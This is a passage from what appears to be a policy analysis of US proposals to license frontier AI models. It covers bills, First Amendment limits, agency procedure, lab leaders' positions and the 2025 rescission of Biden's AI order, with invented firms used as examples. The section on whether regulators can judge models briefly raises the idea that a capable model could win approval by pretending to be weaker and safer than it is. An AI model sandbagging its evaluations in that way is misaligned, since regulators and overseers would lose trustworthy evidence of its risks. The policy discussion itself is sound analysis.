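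They settled on Commerce in the December bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire joined them in sponsoring. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed official. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, a statement by the Center for AI Policy, called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. Developers would assess their own models with a "take-home test", and the office would have 90 days to review the safeguards, according to *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create Federal AI Safety Office*. This is closer to a release license than to Biden's reporting duty, because the review comes before deployment. But the sponsors did borrow the order's figures for computing capacity and connection speed to define a covered data center, as shown in the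 bill's text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

| Proposal | Trigger | What needs permission | Agency | Main conditions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Compute at first, capabilities later | Development, deployment and data centers | New regulator | Notice of large training runs, risk assessments, outside testing, monitoring | Not specified |
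| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Most advanced models; exact line left open | Wide deployment, possibly development | Left open | Compliance with safety standards | Fines, loss of license or market access |
| Blumenthal-Hawley, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Apparently the developer | Independent oversight body | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reports | Agency enforcement and private lawsuits; no amounts |
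| Gladstone AI, February 2024 | Levels of compute set by the agency | Training and deployment | New regulator | Set largely by the agency | Civil and criminal |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Advanced AI | Permits for advanced AI work | Dedicated office | Safe development, monitoring of hardware | Includes civil liability |
| Romney and others, April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, plus a test of purpose | Release | Several options | Safeguards against four extreme risks | Left to later legislation |
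| Romney and others, December 2024 | Frontier models | Review before deployment | Office in Commerce | Self-assessment and a 90-day review | Penalties for violations |

### One open model under three proposals

Suppose Larkfield wants to train a general-purpose model called Kestrel with 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and then let anyone download its weights.

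Under Microsoft's blueprint, Kestrel would almost certainly count as highly capable. Larkfield would have to notify the regulator before training, assess the risks, bring in outside testers and use a licensed data center. Microsoft did not explicitly propose banning open weights, but its conditions leave no obvious way to publish them. The scheme licenses a model for permitted uses in a licensed data center, with monitoring after release, and anyone who downloaded Kestrel could run it unmonitored on their own machines.

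Anderljung and colleagues count open publication as a form of broad deployment, so Kestrel would need a release license if the government adopted one. The answer would depend on what the tests found. The paper sketches four levels of risk:

- **No severe risk, even after likely improvements by users:** Larkfield could publish the weights.
- **No severe risk found, but real uncertainty:** Larkfield might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new dangers for perhaps a year.
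- **Some dangerous uses:** Larkfield would have to screen customers or limit their ability to retrain the model.
- **Severe risks that it cannot reliably control:** Larkfield should not release Kestrel at all, and should consider deleting it.

Larkfield could release Kestrel's weights openly only at the first level. It cannot screen the users of a file that anyone can copy, so at the second or third level it could offer Kestrel only through a service it controlled.

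The Romney framework is the only one of the three that sets a compute threshold in numbers. Kestrel is a general-purpose model trained with twice that much compute, so Larkfield would have to notify the government before training it and get a license before releasing it. Officials would consider only the four extreme risks. If they judged that Kestrel added little to what a terrorist or hacker could already do, they could license it for open release. If it could break into hospital networks, they might allow only vetted customers to use it, as a service. Larkfield would not have needed a license if it had reached the same abilities with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

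### Why none of them became law

Anderljung and colleagues cite polls in which 52% of respondents in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023 supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. Few people had thought much about the question by then, but the idea was not unpopular, so public hostility is not a good explanation.

Biden and his staff called for legislation in general terms, but they never sent Congress a licensing bill or endorsed anyone else's, so supporters in the Senate had to build a majority without the president's help. When Blumenthal opened a hearing four days after the July 2023 pledges, he praised the administration for recognizing the need to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), but he was already looking for enforceable rules. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor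 the risks of open model weights but not restrict their publication for the time being.

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). At a hearing that September with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, he said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office). He and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill before that Congress ended.

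Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had been working with Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich on a separate plan for AI legislation, and the Romney group addressed its framework to them. Their plan came out a month later, on May 15, 2024. It did not include a licensing regime, but encouraged committees to take the much smaller step of working out when the government should require tests before a model's release. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the four senators had left most of the bill-writing to the committees. The Future of Life Institute responded by calling for licenses for the most advanced systems, and in June Gladstone AI (2024) urged Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection, but neither appeal changed the plan.

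Leaving the work to committees was a problem for licensing because the committees disagreed. The main sponsors of licensing sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the Senate Commerce Committee had the stronger claim to a bill about an office in the Commerce Department. In July 2024, the Commerce Committee approved a bill, backed by its chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, to put AISI and its voluntary standards into law. The committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted to regulate AI as lightly as Congress had regulated the internet in the 1990s. In the House, a bipartisan task force recommended in December 2024 that Congress mostly rely on the agencies that already regulated each industry.

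The companies also disagreed. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing, IBM wanted rules for how AI is used, and Google had recommended in May 2023 that existing regulators update their own rules for AI. Companies that published their model weights had reason to object to schemes like Microsoft's. By June 2026, OpenAI was instead asking Congress to write several state AI laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

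The December 2024 bill came closest to turning a senators' licensing plan into law, but it had only fifteen days to pass. Romney and his colleagues introduced it on December 19, after an election that had given Republicans control of the White House and both chambers of Congress. It expired with that Congress on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate.

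## The arguments for and against licensing

Congress never voted on a licensing plan, so it never had to settle the arguments about one. Those arguments became more pressing in 2026, when frontier models showed that they could find and exploit software flaws on their own and several lab leaders asked for binding rules. The case for licensing rests on five premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause severe harm.
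2. The harm may be irreversible once a developer releases a model or a thief copies it.
3. Developers bear too little of the cost of that harm to be careful enough.
4. A regulator can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones.
5. The benefits of requiring permission exceed the costs.

A supporter of licensing has to accept all five claims. For example, someone who thinks models are dangerous but doubts that officials could judge them has reason to want better tests or stricter liability, but not yet licensing.

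### Whether a model could cause severe harm

In 2023 this premise was mostly a forecast. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI from the week of Altman's first Senate hearing, argued that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to predict what harm it would do, and suggested waiting a year or two while funding research. Anthropic was also cautious about binding rules at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the company had expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic asked only for transparency.

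The evidence of danger from hacking is now much stronger. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had rated its coming Astra model "critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The Trump administration had strong political reasons to dismiss the danger, yet took it seriously enough to intervene twice that summer. Its response matters because labs have some commercial interest in making their models sound powerful. The evidence for other dangers is thinner. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting on their own might not be far behind.

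As an alternative to licensing, IBM proposed in 2023 that the government regulate uses of AI instead of models. This works well when a bank uses AI to decide on loans or a hospital uses it to diagnose patients, because regulators can inspect and fine a known business. It works badly for the harms that licensing is meant to prevent, such as break-ins to hospital networks. These are already crimes, and the law can reach a model's developer more easily than an attacker who hides from regulators. Rules for uses also don't address damage that a model causes inside the lab before anyone outside has used it. A government could sensibly have both kinds of rule, since they deal with different problems.

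### Whether the harm can be undone

If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, offers its Heron model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off when something goes wrong. A regulator could then let Larkfield release Heron without permission and order a recall if necessary. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for requiring government approval of frontier models, includes such recall orders. But a recall comes only after the first attack, and it works only while nobody else has the weights.

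Licensing makes the most sense for open release, because nobody can recall published weights, but it would also impose the heaviest burden there. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". A government could remove the financial part of their difficulty by paying for the tests. The rest is harder to solve, because any license that requires a developer to monitor users or withdraw a model amounts to a ban on open release.

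Foreign models also limit what licensing can achieve. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina worried that software developers around the world would build on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's. If Larkfield cannot publish its open model, Kestrel, those developers may download a Chinese model that no American regulator has tested. If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing Kestrel adds little danger, and the regulator should allow it. Refusing a license is useful only while Kestrel is more capable than what attackers can already get, so licensing can give defenders time to fix their systems but cannot keep a capability out of the world permanently.

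The risk that a model will be stolen is a reason to require permission before training, as Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023. But the licensing body could itself become a target. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. (Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST.) The body could reduce this risk by testing models on the labs' own secure computers, so that the weights never leave the lab.

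### Whether developers have enough reason to be careful

Labs already have reasons to be careful, since they would lose customers after a disaster and injured people could sue them. Altman told senators in May 2025 that people want to use products that are generally safe. Senator Hawley suggested in 2023 that lawsuits could take the place of an agency.

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the possible damage is greater than everything a company owns. Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion, and Heron has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $300 billion of damage. The expected damage to society is $3 billion:

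0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion

Larkfield can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is much smaller:

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

If fixing the problem would delay Heron by three months and cost Larkfield $500 million in sales, Larkfield would make more money by releasing Heron now, although everyone else would be much better off if it waited. *Certified Safe* similarly argues, in discussing recalls, that developers accept different levels of risk than regulators do and may benefit from keeping an unsafe model on the market. It adds that developers know far more about their models than officials do and have not been very open about safety.

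Mandatory insurance would close some of the gap without a license, if insurers could price the risk. The argument also applies less to the richest labs, which have more to lose. It applies most to small companies with little money, which most proposals would exempt to protect competition.

The labs have largely conceded that competition pushes them toward carelessness. In the Financial Times on July 1, 2026, Altman proposed an international forum that could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This admission supports some outside check on the labs, though not necessarily a license.

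### Whether a regulator could tell safe models from dangerous ones

This is the weakest of the five premises. Nguyen and colleagues, who want an oversight body, write that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". Models quickly reach the top score on a test, which then stops being informative. Testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate applies to the model as tested, but the developer may change the model the next week. Most of the people who could improve these assessments work for the labs. The Institute for Security and Technology also found that OpenAI's 2026 plan for federal rules depends on measurement methods, thresholds and independent assessors that mostly do not exist yet.

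Approval tests might also work least well on the most dangerous models, because a capable model could deceive its testers. Understanding AI pointed out in 2023 that people who fear superintelligent AI expect it to be good at manipulation, so it could presumably win approval by pretending to be weaker and safer than it is.

Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose twenty frontier models come up for approval in a year and two of them are dangerous. The agency's tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. On average, this is what happens:

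- **Dangerous models stopped:** 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- **Dangerous models approved:** 2 × 0.2 = 0.4
- **Harmless models stopped:** 18 × 0.1 = 1.8

The agency would stop slightly more harmless models than dangerous ones, even with fairly good tests. Licensing might still be worthwhile if a dangerous release would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and a mistaken refusal would cost a few months' sales. But these percentages are invented. No agency yet knows the real ones for its own tests, so a licensing agency could not show whether it was doing more good than harm.

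A regulator could get around this problem by judging the company's precautions as well as the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and saying openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. An inspector can check whether Larkfield limits access to its weights even if nobody can measure exactly how dangerous Heron is.

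### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often compare frontier models to products that already need approval. When the government started licensing each of those products, it couldn't measure everything that mattered, but it could measure something closely connected to the harm.

**Drugs.** Congress first required companies to clear new drugs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1938, a year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Toxicologists could already measure how much of a substance killed a laboratory animal, and such a test would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. They had no reliable way to measure whether a drug worked until randomized trials became established after the Second World War, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962.

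A drug is easier to judge than an AI model because the approved chemical stays the same, whereas developers update their models constantly and attackers search for ways to defeat the safeguards. Still, the staged process of drug testing is worth copying. A company tests a drug on animals, then on a few people, then on many, and keeps monitoring it after it goes on sale. Larkfield could similarly give Heron to a hundred vetted security firms before selling it to everyone.

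A 1926 law gave the Commerce Department the job of certifying aircraft as airworthy. Inspectors could load a wing to see whether it held, run an engine for hours, and measure how an airplane flew and at what speed it stalled. Crashes were common and left wreckage to study, so the standards improved quickly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of approval rules for AI, traces the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, but by then the government had been certifying aircraft for thirty years.

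The FAA approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the factory that makes copies of it. For AI, copying is the easy part because every copy of a model's weights is identical, but approving the design is much harder. Engineers understand why wings break, so they can calculate the load that will break one, but nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what it will do. The closest equivalent is measuring a model's hacking ability, which testers can do fairly directly by letting it attack a copy of a real network.

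Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954, under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission. Engineers could measure radiation, temperature, pressure and the speed of a chain reaction, but they could not calculate how likely a serious accident was. The first comprehensive attempt to do so came in 1975. Regulators dealt with this uncertainty by requiring wide safety margins, containment buildings and, at first, some distance from cities.

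Nuclear reactors are probably the best precedent for licensing a technology whose worst failures nobody has seen. Mark and Scher suggest physical precautions for AI like those used for reactors, such as keeping a model on isolated computers and preventing anyone from copying its weights elsewhere. But reactor designers knew which physical process could cause a disaster and could build a wall around it, while a model that thousands of companies use over the internet has no comparable barrier.

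The precedents for licensing apply better to some AI risks than to others, because some are easier to test. For hacking, testers can watch a model break into a replica network. For biological weapons, they can ask a model questions or see whether it helps novices with harmless laboratory work, but they cannot let anyone finish the weapon. For loss of control, they have to assume that a model behaves the same way outside tests. The precedents therefore support a license limited to hacking risks much better than one covering every severe risk.

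In his essay, Amodei proposes approval rules for AI modeled on the FAA, but he also complains that drug approval takes seven or eight years, partly because regulators assume that new drugs usually fail. His complaint also applies to licensing, because rules that made sense when a product was new can be hard to loosen when it improves.

### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Even a regulator with good tests could do more harm than good. Critics have focused on the power of established companies, competition with China, and the president's ability to misuse the process.

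A licensing system could protect the companies it is supposed to control. Understanding AI warned in 2023 that licenses could entrench leading companies such as Google and OpenAI, because fewer startups would manage to build competing models. Supporters usually answer that a high threshold exempts small companies. That protects a startup that adapts someone else's model, but not one that wants to compete at the frontier, which is the kind an incumbent would most like to stop. The tests would cost such a startup little compared with training. Delay and uncertainty would hurt it more, because investors may not fund a training run if the government might forbid the company to sell the result.

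Incumbents could also gain influence over the regulator. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining "safe". An ordinary government agency would avoid the funding problem but would still need to hire experts who could earn far more at a lab.

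One argument against licensing is that other countries, particularly China, will not wait. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time". He said OpenAI staff joke that each new product is "not available in the EU" because of Europe's long approval process. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a meeting of G20 ministers in September 2026 that the worst outcome would be to miss the benefits of AI and fall behind.

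How much licensing set back the United States would depend heavily on when the government required permission. If Larkfield had to wait 30 days before each release, each model would reach customers a month late, but the delays would not add up, because Larkfield could train the next model in the meantime. If it had to wait two months before each *training run*, and each run depended on the last, it would be six months behind after three generations. A slow license for training could therefore use up much of the American lead, while a short review before release would have a fairly small effect. Mark and Scher argue that approval rules could even help the United States compete, by keeping valuable research and models out of its rivals' hands. Security requirements, which Amodei also wants, could do this, but a government can require good security without controlling releases.

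Political abuse is a more serious problem than delay, because better administration would not fix it. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how this happened in China. In 2022 the government required internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments of public chatbots. Officials then began to withhold approval until satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values", which turned the registry into a license.

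American law protects speech far better than Chinese law does, but Loesel worries that licensing could let officials influence what models say without a censorship law. A lab that has spent billions of dollars on a finished model loses money every day it waits for approval, so officials can extract concessions without refusing an application. He writes that a government might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later one might tell a lab to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". He prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, the government's model-testing center.

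Amodei acknowledges the danger and would limit the government's power to four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A license with narrow grounds for refusal, a deadline and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than one that let officials act in the "public interest".

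Officials can abuse a voluntary system too. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the administration showed its testing program was not really voluntary when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after Trump's June 2026 order. If officials can pressure labs anyway, a statute with clear limits might leave them with less arbitrary power, but only if Congress also restricted the older powers. Otherwise, the president would have both the old powers and the new ones.

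### Free speech and prior restraint

Requiring a license to release a model might violate the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning government action that stops speech before anyone hears it. Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, work at organizations concerned with the dangers of AI, but their paper sets out these obstacles plainly and in detail.

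A court would first have to decide whether a model is speech. The most relevant case is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it, but the government treated it as a munition that needed an export license. A district court ruled that his source code, which other programmers could read and discuss, was protected speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The case ended before reaching the Supreme Court and binds no court today.

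Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the programs used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They think courts would protect a model's output as the user's speech, like anything written with another tool, without giving the model rights of its own. Critics could argue that the distinction between weights and output fails, because weights exist to produce language and a law that blocks them also blocks everything people would have said with them.

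If a court did find that speech was at stake, the form of the law would matter. The government can almost never forbid publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 it persuaded a district court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

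Licensing systems face a less demanding test. Under Supreme Court decisions that Mark and Scher cite, a license that affects speech generally needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A court would also ask whether the law targets what people say. If it does, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; otherwise, it need only be substantially related to an important one. Refusing to license Heron because it can break into hospital networks looks like regulation of conduct. But refusing because it will explain how to make a nerve agent depends on the content of its answers, so the stricter test might apply. Mark and Scher think the government could pass even that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the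 government forbid training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

Their conclusion is reasonable for a narrow license but would not hold for a broad one. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI in 2023 that current First Amendment law would make it difficult to limit AI-generated misinformation, and a license to generate political speech would probably be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Several senators at the 2023 hearing were worried about such misinformation. A law that used the same license to address both misinformation and bioweapons could put the whole scheme at risk.

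### What an agency would need from Congress

Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could set up a licensing system for frontier models without a new statute. The major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress, was a weak objection to Biden's reporting duty but would be a strong objection to licensing. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a federal plan that would have restructured the energy market, and a court would probably treat control over frontier AI the same way. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

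The Defense Production Act would not provide the authority for licensing. Mark and Scher note that its powers over contracts exist to secure supplies for national defense, whereas a license restricts supply. The Act lets the president prevent the hoarding of scarce materials, but model weights are not scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. Its power to collect information, on which Biden's reporting duty rested, gives officials no control over a release. The main exception to their conclusion is export control law, which the administration used in June 2026 to restrict particular models without creating a general licensing system.

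Congress would also have to decide how fast the agency could act. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can add up to 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. By Mark and Scher's count, this takes 208 days, and the steps they list include up to 60 more for a final review. The agency could do some of this work in parallel, but a test it proposed in January might still first apply to models from the following winter.

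Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. That would solve the problem of speed but make political abuse easier, since public comment and written reasons are among the main protections against an agency that favors the president's friends. As a compromise, Congress could let the agency update its technical tests quickly but require the full procedure before it adds a new ground for refusal.

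Even an agency that decided quickly would need strong evidence. Courts can strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. If Larkfield sued over a refusal, the agency would have to explain why Heron's test results meant that Heron was too dangerous to sell, and the immaturity of the tests would make that explanation harder to defend.

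### How the lab leaders changed their positions

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told senators that he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a license. He later moved away from licensing, while Dario Amodei moved toward it.

On May 8, 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said, "No. I think some policy is good," but added that experience had made him "more afraid that it could go too far".

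Cruz's question was loaded, and someone could oppose a heavy-handed European process while supporting a narrow license for the most powerful models. But Altman did not draw that distinction or mention his earlier proposal. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that another party was now in power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company had published its own licensing plan in 2023, agreed with Altman and said "we have to be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements".

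In 2026, OpenAI settled on a middle position, supporting mandatory testing but not mandatory approval. At the AI Impact Summit early that year, Altman said the world might need "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programs (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). In the US, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI's job would be to test models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The same month, Altman asked Congress for more money for testing and opposed mandatory approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund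 AI testing*.

Later that June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

On June 10, 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block or reverse model releases. He had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but now wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would test every model above a compute threshold.

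Hassabis's proposal of July 14 falls between the two. At first, labs would voluntarily share their models with the new standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the process was shown to work, taking part would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. He wanted the body to be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, fourteen months after Smith had warned the Senate about preapproval.

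| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a release | When testing becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Only the developer | When CAISI has the capacity |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency or authorized private evaluators | The government, for four listed risks | From the start |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | At first only the developer; later, the body could in effect keep a model off the US market | After a voluntary period |

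Axios described the three leaders as converging, and they do agree on outside testing before release. They disagree about whether anyone other than the developer should be able to block a release, the power that distinguishes licensing from testing. Altman's international forum would come closer to licensing than OpenAI's domestic plan, because it could withhold frontier models from countries and companies that broke its rules.

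Self-interest could explain any of these positions. Licensing helps a company that expects to pass the tests by slowing its rivals, while a company about to release a powerful model benefits if no one can veto the release. Altman's later position is harder to defend because he said in 2023 that he wanted licenses for much more powerful future systems, not the models of the day. By September 2026, his company was about to release a model that it rated "critical" for hacking, and he was still defending a voluntary review. He told Axios that OpenAI had "of course" taken part. He also said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony, and blamed its failure on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating "the right things" without slowing innovation.

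## What ended and what survived when the administration changed in 2025

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs but did not affect the companies' pledges or AISI. A Biden export rule on chips and model weights remained formally in effect until November 2026, although nobody enforced it. California and New York wrote some of the federal ideas that had been dropped into state law, and the administration tried to stop them.

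### Two orders in four days

Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, on January 20, 2025. It gives no reason specific to AI, and its opening complaints are about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy.

Revoking an order cancels its instructions to agencies but does not undo work they have already finished, so three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and find any actions that might get in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and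 consistent with applicable law". Where that took time, they had to give companies every exemption the existing rules allowed. The order also set deadlines of 60 days for revising the rules on the government's own use of AI and 180 days for a new AI action plan.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, three days before he issued the second order, but people often credit the second order with the revocation. Trump did so himself in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

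### What happened to each instrument

| Instrument | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training reports | Biden's order, using the Defense Production Act | The instruction to collect them ended at once |
| BIS's proposed rule on quarterly reports | The same | It never took effect, so there was nothing to repeal |
| Proposed checks on foreign cloud customers | Emergency powers over foreign transactions | The emergency continued, but the rule was still only a proposal in March 2025 |
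| 2023 company commitments | The companies' own promises | The government never withdrew them |
| AISI and its testing agreements | Commerce's existing powers, and contracts | They continued, and AISI became CAISI in June 2025 |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | White House budget office memoranda, partly required by statute | New memoranda replaced them in April 2025 and kept much of the structure |
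| Biden's order on AI data centers | A separate executive order | It lasted until July 23, 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Enforcement was called off in May 2025; formal repeal came in November 2026 |

The training reports ended just as companies began to release models above the reporting threshold. Commerce could still have surveyed the labs, because the Defense Production Act had not changed, but the president no longer wanted it to. Most of the order's other assignments were one-time tasks that agencies had completed in 2024, such as writing NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. The revocation did not withdraw the documents they produced, which were mostly advice.

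The proposed cloud rule drew on orders from both Trump and Biden. Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, and Biden's order added a requirement to report those customers' large training runs. In March 2025 the White House notified Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect". This preserved the legal basis for the identity checks, but Biden's instruction about training runs was no longer in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal that month.

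The 2023 commitments, which had never depended on an executive order, became less visible. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had removed a page about the commitments from its website. The company said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing its progress.

The new administration kept much of Biden's policy on the government's own use of AI. Biden's budget office had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI systems, and test any system that could affect people's rights or safety. The replacement rules, issued in April 2025, kept the officers and the lists, and still required testing for "high-impact" uses. Congress had required the lists in a 2022 statute, so the administration could not have dropped that requirement by memorandum.

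Trump also initially left in place Biden's order of January 14, 2025 on building AI data centers. It was not among the 78 items, and the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show that Trump revoked it in July with an order of his own. The new administration did not object to an active federal role in AI when the aim was to build more of it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule was issued under an export control statute, so the revocation of the AI order did not affect it. Most of the rule concerned chips, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains. Companies could ship advanced chips to a group of close allies without a license. BIS would normally refuse licenses for arms-embargoed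 countries, including China. For every other country, it would normally approve exports up to the country's allocation and refuse any beyond it.

The rule exempted small orders, up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips per customer each year. Large cloud companies could get a single authorization to build data centers around the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States.

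The rule also contained what the law firm Steptoe called the first-ever export controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have had these effects on Heron, Larkfield's closed model, which is just above that threshold:

- Larkfield could put Heron on its own servers in Brazil without a license, because it is an American company, provided the site met the rule's security requirements.
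- It would need a license to give the weights to an Indian company, since India was not on the list of allies.
- A Brazilian lab that trained a similar model at home on chips covered by US export controls would also need an American license to send the weights to India.

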